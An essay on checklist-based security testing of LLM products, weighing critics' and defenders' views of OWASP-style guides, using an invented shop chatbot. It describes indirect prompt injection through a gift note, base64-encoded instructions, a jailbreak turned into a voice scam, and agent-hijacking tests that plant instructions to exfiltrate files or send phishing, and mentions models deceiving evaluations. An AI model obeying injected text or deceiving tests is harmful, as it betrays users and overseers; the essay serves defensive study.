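# Checklist-based security testing of AI products: the critics' case and the replies

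## What a checklist assessment of an AI product involves

In checklist-based security testing of AI products, testers attack a product built on a large language model (LLM), following a published list or guide, and report the results item by item. An LLM is a program that continues text. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that reads a manager's email, is the whole product around the LLM, including its instructions, data sources, tools and permissions. Companies often have outsiders test such products before launch, and many testers decide what to test using the same few documents. The best known is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranked list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August and, by its own count, had more than 10,000 downloads in two days.

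An assessment counts as checklist testing when the items in such a document determine what the testers try and when they may stop. Critics think the practice lags behind real attackers and leaves clients overconfident. Defenders reply that shared methods improve the work of the weakest testers and let buyers compare results. Both sides are describing the same process, which goes roughly as follows.

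### What the testers examine

In this invented example, which resembles many real products, an online shop has a support chatbot that can read orders and issue refunds. The chatbot runs on a model that the shop probably rents from an AI company. The shop's developers have given the model instructions that customers never see, telling it to answer questions about orders, stay polite and refuse refunds after thirty days. When a customer asks something, ordinary software fetches the order record and relevant help pages and gives them to the model along with the question, a step that engineers call retrieval. The model can also call tools, which means that it writes a request in a set format and another program carries it out. Permissions determine whether that program will refund any order in the database or only orders that belong to the logged-in customer.

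Talking to the chatbot exposes only some of the faults in this arrangement. That is why IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, covers both output testing, which tests the product without looking inside it, and component testing, which examines its parts. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to send requests straight to the program behind a tool, bypassing the model, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions offers no firm protection against an attacker's text. If the shop's thirty-day rule is only in those instructions, a well-chosen message might get around it, whereas a date check in the refund program would apply regardless of the message. OWASP also counts it as a failure when the search index returns another customer's data, even if the model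 leaves that data out of its reply.

Somebody also has to decide which attacker to imitate. A threat model describes the system, its weak points and the people who might exploit them. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank hands them lockpicks, it learns about its doors but not about whether someone could talk an employee into opening the vault. The threat model therefore largely determines the coverage in advance, meaning which kinds of weakness and which parts of the system the testers try, and how deeply.

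### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The attacker can type the text into the chat or, in indirect prompt injection, place it in data that the model reads. Suppose the shop lets the buyer of a gift attach a note, and the chatbot reads that note when the recipient asks where the parcel is. The buyer could put instructions to the model in the note, and the model would read them while it had access to the recipient's account.

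A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. The two terms overlap in practice, and the entry *LLM01* in an earlier edition of OWASP's list gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The distinction still matters to the shop, because a customer who jailbreaks the chatbot into swearing mostly embarrasses the shop, whereas the gift note could harm somebody who only asked about a parcel.

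Developers can tell the model which text to trust, and this helps, but nothing enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text. An LLM has no such separation. The instructions, help pages, gift note and question all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark outside text as data, filter out suspicious phrases, or train the model to give priority to instructions. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but they don't create a boundary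 between instructions and data.

David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with privileges, and the attack gets it to use them for someone who lacks them. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this vulnerability, and advises them to limit what a misled model can reach. The people behind the OWASP list agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that they tell designers to assume the instruction boundary will eventually fail.

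A tester who finds that a shop's database code keeps commands separate from typed text has good reason to say that SQL injection won't work there. But when a tester's prompt injection attempts against an AI product all fail, other attempts might still succeed.

### Who orders the test, and what comes back

A test can start with a corporate customer's security questionnaire, an insurer's application form, a regulator's rule, or a manager's decision about whether to launch the product. IMDA observes that companies generally test to show compliance with regulations, and that more of them now also see testing as a way to win users' trust. Some want an outside tester. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, which describes an assessment for Singapore Airlines, argues that outsiders find blind spots. The argument is reasonable, though Resaro has an interest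 in making it because it sells such tests.

The work goes by several names. A penetration test is a commissioned, time-limited attempt to break into a system, ending in a written report. Red teaming is testing by people or programs acting as an adversary. The term came from Cold War military exercises by way of computer security, and AI companies now use it for most adversarial testing. As CSET warned in 2023, red-teaming a model therefore does not by itself make the model safe or secure.

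Testers send attacks to the product and record its replies. Some use a static attack set, a collection of inputs that they reuse unchanged on every system. Others use adaptive attacks, which they revise to suit the target's responses or defenses. When the Paris firm PRISM Eval tested AskMax, the passenger chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, it used a tool that rewrote its prompts as it went along, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

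A judge then decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a text-matching rule or another model; CSET's survey of red-teaming software found model judges in over half of the evaluation tools. Testers can use these verdicts to calculate an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of attack goals achieved at least once. If the only goal is to get a chatbot to reveal an address and one try in ten works, the rate is 10 percent by attempts and 100 percent by goals.

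The client receives a report that usually opens with a summary for managers, then sets out the scope, the method and a table of findings by severity, with advice on repairs. For AI products, OWASP also asks for steps to reproduce each finding, the rate at which it recurred, and a list of what the testers did not cover. The recurrence rate matters because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, a property called nondeterminism.

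"Pass" and "critical" in such a report are judgements. IMDA holds that no single baseline fits every product, so each organisation sets its own threshold. Under OWASP's procedure, a product can pass even when an attack technically succeeds, if the client accepts the harm as mild or unlikely enough. A report with the line "no critical findings" may therefore contain a dozen less severe ones.

### A risk list, a testing guide and a certificate

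Sales material tends to treat three kinds of document as one. One kind, the risk list, ranks types of weakness but does not itself explain how to test for them. OWASP's Top 10 is an example, and it describes each risk with attack scenarios and remedies. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams use it as a coverage checklist, which can show that a team considered ten types of risk. Nobody can earn a certificate in it, since according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the list "does not impose rules or certification requirements".

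OWASP acknowledges this limit for its older and more famous Top 10, the one for web applications. It calls that list an awareness document and, for anyone who uses it as a testing standard, "the bare minimum and just a starting point". Insecure design, an entry in the 2021 edition, is beyond the reach of most forms of testing. In *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), NVISO's penetration testers add that the categories have grown broader and less concrete over the years.

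A testing guide is a published document that says which tests to run and how. OWASP publishes one alongside its Top 10 list, and the similar names cause some of the confusion between the two. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 numbered tests, of which fourteen cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. It has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, which share a single entry in the Top 10. A tester who has followed a guide and kept the records can show the results of particular attacks, run in a particular way on a particular version. That is much more than a list can show, though it still leaves out any attack that no one thought to include in the guide.

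The third document is a certificate, or an auditor's report that serves the same purpose. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of audit report on a service company's controls. An auditor checks whether the organisation has security procedures and follows them, such as limiting who can open the customer database, reporting incidents, and closing leavers' accounts on time. The auditor doesn't have to send the chatbot any hostile messages. In a University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar claims that neither standard covers prompt injection at all. A shop could properly hold both documents and still have a chatbot that pays refunds to anyone who words the request the right way.

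### The shop's ten passes

Suppose the shop hires a firm to test its chatbot "against the OWASP Top 10". The list includes risks but no tests, so the firm makes up one test for each risk.

| Listed risk (2026 order) | The single attempt |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A typed request to set aside the shop's instructions |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A request for another customer's address |
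| Excessive agency (more power than the task needs) | A request for a refund after the thirty days |
| Supply chain | A check of one software component for known flaws |
| Data and model poisoning | A check of who can edit the help pages |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | One very long message |
| Misinformation | A question about a warranty the shop does not offer |
| Hidden context exposure | A request to see the shop's instructions |
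| Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the search index) | A search for a staff document from a customer's account |
| Improper output handling | A request for a reply containing web code |

The chatbot refuses the requests it should refuse, the checks find no problems, and all ten items pass. The testers write "no critical findings" on the first page of their report, and the shop launches.

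This test is less thorough than OWASP's own guidance allows. Nobody repeated an attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot will behave on the next run. Nobody reworded an attempt after a refusal, tried injection through a gift note as well as the chat window, or sent a request directly to the refund program. It is hard to say how common such tests are, but OWASP published criteria to help buyers tell real adversarial testing from "superficial 'jailbreak-only' offerings", which suggests that buyers encounter superficial tests fairly often.

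### Security theater and compliance theater

Critics call assessments like the shop's "security theater". Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, wrote in a 2022 essay that he coined the term in 2003 for "measures that look like they're doing something but aren't". His main examples came from airports and office lobbies after the attacks of September 2001, such as checking IDs at the door "even though terrorists have IDs". Popik, in the etymology page *Security Theater*, also traces the phrase to Schneier's 2003 book *Beyond Fear*.

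Compliance theater is activity that produces evidence of meeting a requirement without providing the security the requirement was meant to bring. It is usually aimed at whoever checks the evidence, such as a procurement officer with a questionnaire, who may never use the product.

Neither term implies lying, although some people do lie. A firm can report attacks it never ran, or sell a stock collection of jailbreaks as original research. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* repeats OWASP's warning to buyers about the second practice. Honest work that proves little is far more interesting and, I suspect, more common.

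John Kelsey and Schneier borrow the term "rational astrology" for part of this. It describes something people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, when there is little evidence that it does. They give two causes. The person who chooses a security measure often isn't the person it protects, and finds it easier to follow an outdated rule than to persuade a boss to drop it. Institutions also sometimes have to show regulators, customers or a court that they did everything they could, even when they could do little.

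Official approvals can also fail to reflect reviewers' findings, even without forgery. ProPublica reported, in an article that Schneier quotes, that US government reviewers looking at a Microsoft cloud service in late 2024 recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The federal programme that approves such services authorised it anyway, but cautioned agencies that might buy it.

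The shop's testers honestly reported ten passes in ten attempts, but the shop could still believe something that those attempts didn't show. To find out whether it bought a fake, a thin test or a thorough one, the shop would have to ask for the log of inputs and replies, because "no critical findings" would look the same in all three reports.

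## The critics' case against testing from fixed guides

The shop's ten passes were genuine but proved little, and critics of checklist testing think that is the normal result. They give four reasons. Published guides go out of date faster than anyone revises them. Testers are rewarded for finishing the list, whereas real attackers improvise. A single pass is weak evidence about a system that answers differently each time. Clients also take the results as stronger evidence of security than they are.

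Any of these could be true even if the others were false, and each calls for a different fix. The critics also disagree about what is wrong. Some think testers follow a script too closely, while others, including the academics who accused AI red teaming of being security theater in 2024, think testers have hardly any script.

### The charge of theater

Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know what companies had done when they said they had red-teamed a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises that left a public record: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also sorts 104 research papers by type of risk and method of attack.

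The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to choose what to attack next. Testers in one exercise looked for risks to national security, but more often they were asked to find anything harmful. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, whereas crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes per task. The organisers of three exercises published examples of the bad behaviour they found, and only one of the three published every attack, 38,961 in all. All six exposed problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

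Feffer and colleagues separate risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, from risks that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with the disputed risks, and just 33 dealt with the agreed risks at all. A shop with customers' addresses in its database should worry about the agreed risks first.

Time limits also shaped what the testers found. Some of those with little time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there, so areas that were harder to attack might go untested. Handpicked experts with more time looked at different risks in greater depth. The hurried testers had broad instructions and chose their own targets rather than following a checklist, so their results aren't evidence against checklists.

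Some critics worry about how regulators and the public interpret red teaming. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times but did not specify who should do it, how long it should last, or what testers should report. Companies could therefore answer almost any concern about a model by saying they had red-teamed it. Feffer and colleagues argue that appeals to red teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater" because they reassure regulators without offering a concrete solution. Since companies often said little about what they had fixed, the researchers feared that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process".

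They see some value in red teaming. In all six exercises it brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they allow that companies may do good work in private. They propose more structure, with public guidelines, agreed contents for reports, and a bank of questions for teams to answer before, during and after a test. Their evidence is limited because they found the six cases through news stories and company reports, and they mostly studied models rather than the applications that a shop or an airline builds on top of them. They were criticising vague testing, which is close to the opposite of testing from a checklist.

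### Guides age faster than anyone revises them

Some of the people who write the guides make this complaint themselves. A group of them, from bodies including OWASP and the US standards agency NIST, met near Washington in April 2026. Goldman (2026) sat in on the meeting and wrote in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that the rules were "struggling to keep up". Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI Exchange, told Goldman that new models can find weaknesses in AI systems quickly and in bulk, often before the developers know of them. Apostol Vassilev of NIST said that no finite set of guardrails holds against every hostile prompt, so AI security is "not a static problem" that a company can solve once.

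Publishing a guide can itself make it go out of date faster. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small AI security research group, says in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that publication often contaminates benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scores. BIML's complaint is about benchmarks, but it also applies to any fixed set of attacks. Once the prompts are public, a developer can train a model to refuse them, deliberately or by accident, and the product will then pass without being any harder to attack in other ways.

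Microsoft's red team makes a further argument, which applies however often a guide is updated. The team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", but a new model may be capable of harm that nobody has yet defined, and someone has to think of a harm before anyone can write a test for it. In one operation, for example, the team jailbroke a leading model, gave it a set of persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim and talk them into a scam.

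Microsoft's team sees value in benchmarks, which make it easy to compare models on the same data and take far less human effort than red teaming. A red team's discoveries can also become new benchmarks. The critics' most useful distinction is between benchmarks and red teaming. A fixed guide belongs with benchmarks, even though the testers who follow one may call their work red teaming.

Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village at DEF CON, draws a similar distinction in an essay in the first *Hackers' Almanack*, which the conference's organisers released in early February 2025, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The essay appears in the section on AI, which DEF CON headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell writes that evaluations look for known problems, like the routine tests in ordinary software, while red teaming looks for unknown ones. He argues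 that a team writing evaluations will miss some use or edge case, however large the team is.

None of this measures how far the guides lag. Goldman reports the impressions of people at a meeting, and Cattell and Microsoft's team argue from both principle and long experience.

### A list rewards finishing it

Suppose the shop's tester finds, on the third of ten items, that the chatbot reacted oddly to something in a gift note. An attacker would drop everything else and spend a week on the note. The tester has a fixed number of days and a contract that promises a result for every item, so the tester writes down the oddity and moves on. The client gets a full table, but the tester, without being lazy, has left the most promising lead unexplored.

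In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a developer who built automated testing tools at the company Giskard admits to having helped cause confusion about what counts as red teaming. Those tools made it easy to run a set of hostile prompts against a model, collect the outputs, produce a nice report and call the whole thing red teaming. The developer writes that the hard part is understanding a particular system and its users, and imagining how it could fail "in ways nobody put on a checklist". That takes time and "certainly doesn't fit neatly into a slide deck".

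Testing from a list can also waste effort on attacks that don't suit the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of malicious instructions encoded in base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. A large model may decode the text and follow the instructions, but a small one may be unable to decode it, so testing a small model for that attack is probably a waste of resources. The team therefore begins with what a system can do and where people will use it, and works backwards from the harm to the attack. Software that automates attacks can't choose which kinds of failure to look for either, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) points out.

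The risks that testers look for may reflect convenience. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice tends to cover narrow slices of risk that are easy to measure, match what regulators ask for, or have caused public controversy. A checklist based on those risks would pass the same bias on to everyone who used it.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the broadest version of the complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds anything. Early on, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might suffer if the system worked as planned. For the shop, that means asking whether a chatbot should be able to issue refunds. A tester who arrives a week before launch with a list of attacks is too late to raise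 that question. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming now concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the people, software and organisations around them.

### A tick says little about a system that varies

If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once will usually record a pass. Ordinary security testing has less of this problem because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to grade. When a prompt gets a harmful reply from a model, it is often unclear how likely the same prompt is to do so again, why it worked, and whether everyone would agree that the reply was harmful.

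Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* therefore advises testers to run each prompt several times and report risk as a probability, which it calls an enormous shift from the "found it, fix it" habit of penetration testing. But repetition solves only part of the problem. Fifty refusals in a row are good evidence of how a model handles that one wording, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a paraphrase. Cattell argues that nobody can test every input to an AI model and so guarantee that it is safe.

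This objection also applies to inventive attackers. A hacker who breaks a chatbot once has shown that it can fail, which may be enough to justify a repair, but not how often it would fail for a customer. CSET reports that the organisers of DEF CON's 2024 event required participants to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and that a team of judges worked through the weekend assessing each report by hand. Nearly 500 people took part, and the village paid $7,850 in bounties to 48 of them. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

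### The client reads more than the test showed

The claim "tested against the OWASP Top 10" turns a weak test into security theater when it passes from the tester to the shop's managers, and from them to an insurer, and each reader takes it to mean that the chatbot is secure. A company that knew it had bought ten single attempts could judge the result accordingly.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Klain, 2026) argues that people misunderstand the purpose of testing. Klain, a software tester, was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a much broader set of evaluations because more capable models can deceive tests more easily. Klain replies that if a model can do that, nobody can know whether the evaluations expose the behaviour that matters, and more of them won't help. Klain also holds that "complete test coverage" means nothing and that the mission of testing is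 not to give people confidence. The conclusion that more evaluations won't help goes further than the argument supports. More tests can't show that a system has no faults, but they can find faults, which is useful even if nobody becomes more confident in the system.

BIML thinks even a good score would measure the wrong thing. Today's security benchmarks mostly measure how well a model performs security tasks, such as finding a bug, and a model can excel at those while remaining easy to attack. The institute calls these benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater". It compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry was preoccupied with one famous kind of bug and with penetration testing. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called BIML's paper a "good report", and Purdue University announced that McGraw, the institute's co-founder, would present the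 argument in a November seminar, *No Security Meter for AI* (2026).

Other critics are angrier. Schulhoff warns in the subtitle of *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "people are about to get hurt". Schulhoff knows the subject well, having run HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, but also runs a crowdsourced red-teaming platform that competes with the products being criticized.

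### Less script or more

These critics use the same terms, which hides a disagreement among them. Giskard's former apologist and Microsoft's team think the valuable part of a test can't be specified in a document. They worry that a tester will stop thinking in order to move on to the next item.

Feffer and colleagues worry that testers without an agreed method will report whatever seems interesting, leaving outsiders unable to tell a serious exercise from a token one. Others share this concern. When NIST asked for comments on red teaming, even firms with experience of it asked for concrete guidance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a field moving from "clever adversarial prompting" towards disciplined engineering, and calls for automated attacks to be tied more closely to documents such as OWASP's Top 10. The Giskard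 developer wants testers to spend their time on nearly the opposite.

BIML doubts that any test, scripted or improvised, can measure security, so it belongs to neither side. It puts its hope in how companies design and build their systems. Its example from ordinary software is the Building Security In Maturity Model, which it describes as a de facto "process-driven" standard. BIML's alternative is therefore also a shared document, but one about a company's work rather than its product's answers.

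Several critics of fixed guides also want some standardisation. Cattell wants people to hunt for unknown problems, but also wants standard formats for evaluations and a formal programme through which outsiders can report flaws. Majumdar and colleagues regret the loss of critical thinking, but say that much of what passes for red teaming could be structured and automated. They also want standard templates for reporting flaws, and warn that without a process for fixing what testers find, the work becomes "a performative exercise". Microsoft's team leaves open how red teams should standardise their methods so that they can communicate their findings, and says that individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

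### Which claims count against guides as such

The two camps of critics rely on different claims. Those who want less scripted testing must show that guides become outdated or that checklists make testers less alert. Those who want more scripting need neither claim, and would rather not concede the second because it counts against their own proposal.

| Claim | Who relies on it | What it condemns |
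|---|---|---|
| Guides age faster than anyone revises them | Critics of fixed lists | Stopping when the guide is finished |
| A list rewards finishing it | Critics of fixed lists | Possibly the guide itself |
| A tick says little about a varying system | Both camps | Single attempts, scripted or not |
| The client reads too much into the result | Both camps, and above all those who want structure | Treating a finished test as proof of security |

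Passing a guide's tests means less as the guide ages, but failing one still reveals a fault in the product. For example, Microsoft's team found that an outdated video component in one AI application let an attacker's file reach internal systems, a well-known type of flaw that a competent checklist might include. Passes are also limited because no guide can include harms that nobody has defined yet. That is a good reason to spend some of the test outside the guide, but not to discard the guide.

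Nondeterminism is, if anything, a reason to use a stricter guide. A checklist can include an instruction to repeat every attempt fifty times and report the rate, and testers who improvise are more likely to forget this than testers who have the instruction in front of them.

One reason readers may overread a checklist is that a table with every row filled in looks complete in a way that a log of attacks doesn't. But Feffer and colleagues found the same false comfort in a company's bare statement that it had red-teamed its model. One remedy is to list the untested areas, as OWASP asks testers to do because it counts such gaps as findings in their own right, though a client can still ignore the list.

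The remaining claim, that a list makes testers less inventive, is the only one of the four that could condemn guides outright. But the fault may instead lie with contracts that pay for completed items and leave no time for anything else. To condemn the guide itself, a critic would have to show that testers with a list and time to go beyond it find less than equally skilled testers without one. The Giskard developer doesn't believe this, and says that everybody should run the standard set of prompts as a first step. The hurried testers in Feffer and colleagues' cases narrowed their attacks without a list, and a list might have pushed them on to the harder areas. Neither those researchers nor the practitioners compared testers with and without a list.

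## The defenders' case for shared testing methods

The people who write testing guides compare a guided test with what the client would probably have got otherwise, and rarely claim that following a guide makes a product secure. In a Vienna conference talk, Meucci and Morana (2026), who wrote the first draft of the *AI Testing Guide*, offered it as an alternative to "ad hoc assessments or vendor claims". When OWASP (2025) published the finished guide, it described the need for a "standardized and repeatable way to verify that AI behaves safely as intended".

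Defenders make four arguments for shared testing methods. A minimum set of checks stops inexperienced testers from missing known problems, a common scope lets buyers compare offers and reports, a shared vocabulary lets people pool findings and fix them, and an explicit list shows what a tester left out. Each argument depends on assumptions about testers or clients that could turn out to be false.

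### A minimum for the weakest tester

Suppose the shop hires someone who is good at testing websites but has never tested a chatbot. They might type some hostile messages into the chat window and stop there. OWASP lists checks that a newcomer could easily miss. One is to delete a source document and confirm that the search index and any stored copies no longer contain it. Without that check, the chatbot might keep quoting a refund policy the shop withdrew months ago. Another is to plant hostile text by a route that a real attacker could use, such as a comment on a support ticket, instead of pasting it into the prompt.

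The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets minimum requirements even for testers it has vetted. Its CHECK scheme approves companies to test government systems, and the *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires testers to look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. For web applications, they must cover OWASP's older Top 10 and try to exploit what they find. They must repeat tests with different user roles, because a system may behave differently for users with different privileges. Each team leader needs a senior professional title, so the NCSC evidently thinks that even skilled testers need a minimum standard.

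These rules leave plenty for the tester to decide. CHECK companies must prioritize the areas of greatest risk, and they fall short of the standard if they rely heavily on automated scanners without interpreting the results. OWASP's prompt injection procedure likewise begins with a collection of known attacks, then tells testers to tailor them to the product, which it calls "a creative process", so a tester who only runs the collection has not followed the procedure. The Giskard developer similarly wanted everybody to run the standard prompts first and then think.

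This argument holds only if known problems are common in real products. Help Net Security, summarising OWASP's guide for buyers, reports that most companies' AI deployments are still simple chatbots and assistants, which tend to fail in familiar ways such as jailbreaks and leaked data, but it gives no counts. The argument also assumes that weak testers miss these problems without a checklist, and that a checklist doesn't tempt better testers to stop early.

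### Offers that a buyer can compare

A client usually has to choose a tester before seeing any of the tester's work. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) reports interviews with 54 people in the mostly British market for penetration tests, including testers, clients and the bodies that set requirements for both. One client described a market "shrouded in mystery and myth", where you almost "need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Firms also sold different services under the name "penetration test". Some exploited the weaknesses they found, if the client agreed, while others by default only checked that a weakness was real and reasoned about what an attacker could do with it.

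If every bidder quotes for the same scope, the client can compare prices for roughly the same work. One tester admitted that a shared definition might be wrong at first, but called it "a stake in the ground".

Buyers of AI tests have a similar difficulty, and OWASP has a guide that tries to help them. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testing firms, responded in August 2026 with a standard for firms that test AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that buyers need to know whether a provider has "the right expertise and methodologies". CREST assesses a firm's skills, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Its assessors expect tests to cover the whole system, including data sources, tools and any other software that acts on the model's output. A firm working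 to that standard would have examined the shop's refund program as well as its chat window.

CREST stands to benefit from this argument, and so do the members who praised the standard in Tarre's article, because accreditation helps them win work. The 2016 interviews also suggest that accreditation has limits, since clients often couldn't tell firms apart, even some with CREST or CHECK approval. Accreditation is evidence about the firm, and a client could still buy a superficial test from a good one.

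The comparison argument holds only if two testers with the same scope do similar work, so that a difference between their reports reflects a difference between the products. Buyers must also care about quality. Testers told Knowles and colleagues that clients chose mainly on price, and one said that clients "are just looking for a tick in the box". For such buyers, a common scope mostly makes it easier to find the cheapest firm that will meet the requirement.

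### One name for one fault

Suppose a different firm tests the shop's chatbot each year for three years, and each finds that instructions in a gift note can be used to access another customer's account. The first firm calls this a jailbreak, the second calls it indirect prompt injection and the third calls it data poisoning. The managers could easily conclude that the chatbot has had three different faults and that they have fixed two of them.

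In ordinary penetration testing, clients have found it hard to track their security over time or compare one firm's results with another's, because testers used their own severity scales. The best-known public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each weakness a number. Many of the testers whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed disliked it, partly because it missed cases where several medium weaknesses combine into a serious one. Testers strongly opposed a compulsory scale because they thought their own scoring was where they added value. Some would accept a compromise in which every report also gave the unmodified CVSS score.

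OWASP has tried to provide common names for AI risks. Sankar and Dunn complained in their proposal for a red-teaming project, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, that no guidelines linked the Top 10 for LLM applications to established ways of modelling threats and classifying vulnerabilities. The 2026 edition of the list partly fills this gap. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the ten risks are now mapped to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogues of attackers' techniques. A security team that already files its other incidents under those headings can file the gift-note fault there too.

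Shared methods also let one group build on another's work. Researchers at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, a framework for testing AI agents (LLM applications that carry out tasks with tools) in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task and plants hostile instructions in the data it will read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, adopted this framework instead of starting from scratch. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding three risks that AgentDojo had not covered. The new tests planted instructions to run a stranger's program on the user's computer, send out the user's files in bulk, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to obey in all three areas, and it published the improved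 framework for others to use.

CAISI calls public frameworks "an important foundation for enabling security research", but like the critics, it says that researchers have to keep improving the frameworks and that testers have to develop attacks for each system they test.

AgentDojo is public research, but clients usually keep commercial test reports private, for good reasons. The pooling argument therefore holds only if clients or testers release at least the type and number of their findings, and if testers apply the labels in the same way.

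Shared names help with repairs only if somebody looks for the cause. Of the 32 people from testing firms in the 2016 study, only seven said their reports included any analysis of root causes, and interviewees complained that clients fixed single instances and then saw the same issues at the next test. The shop could block the phrase that the tester used in the gift note, but it would do better to stop the chatbot from acting on instructions in notes, for instance by requiring the customer to confirm any change to an account.

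### A record of what nobody tried

The log of an improvised test shows what the tester tried, but a client can't easily work out from it what the tester never thought of, because nobody wrote down beforehand what a full test would include. If the tester uses a checklist, the client can look for items left blank.

OWASP, which treats untested areas as findings, also tells testers to set the minimum coverage before they start, including which parts of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. The NCSC similarly requires CHECK reports to name the systems that the client placed out of scope, explain any sampling, and mention restrictions that affected the work. When a client insists on a test that the testing company thinks inappropriate, the report must record both the company's advice and the client's decision. If the shop's testers had worked under that rule and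 objected to making only ten single attempts, readers of the full report would have seen the objection.

A client can still get around this by drawing the scope narrowly. Several clients who needed CHECK tests told Knowles and colleagues that other organisations did so on purpose, because the scheme punished them for whatever the testers found. Two testers had heard the same. A report can cover everything in such a scope and still miss the part of the system that matters most to an attacker's victims.

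A list also exposes only the omissions that its writers foresaw, so it can't show that a tester skipped a new kind of attack. The defenders' argument depends on testers marking their gaps honestly and on readers looking past the summary page, which may leave the gaps out. The list doesn't have to be complete, because even an old one reveals more about what a tester skipped than no list does.

### The older dispute over penetration testing

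Penetration testers were debating standardisation long before companies had chatbots to test. Knowles and colleagues worked with the British Standards Institution, where co-author McGarr worked, to study whether penetration testing needed new standards. Interviewees' answers varied with the part of the job they were asked about.

Testers wanted the freedom to choose how they attack a system and to suit each test to the client. No firm in the study followed a single published method. Half of the 32 interviewees from testing firms mentioned OWASP in general terms, but only three named its testing guide for web applications, and one described the firm's method as "a combination of everybody's". One tester thought even experienced testers could not meet an existing OWASP standard for web applications in the short time clients were willing to buy. Another worry was that a very specific standard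 would make clients pay for checks they didn't need.

Interviewees were much more supportive of standardising what happens before and after the attack. Eighteen testers and five clients backed common definitions of the services on sale, although the interviewers did not have time to ask everyone. Testers were satisfied with their own reports but called other firms' reports "shocking" and "appalling". *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2015) made three proposals based on the same interviews: common terms for different levels of test, guidelines for reports, and guidance for auditors who use test results as evidence. None of these specifies what a tester should attack. Financial regulators have since moved in this direction. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024)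 gives testers of financial firms a report template and lists better standardisation as an aim.

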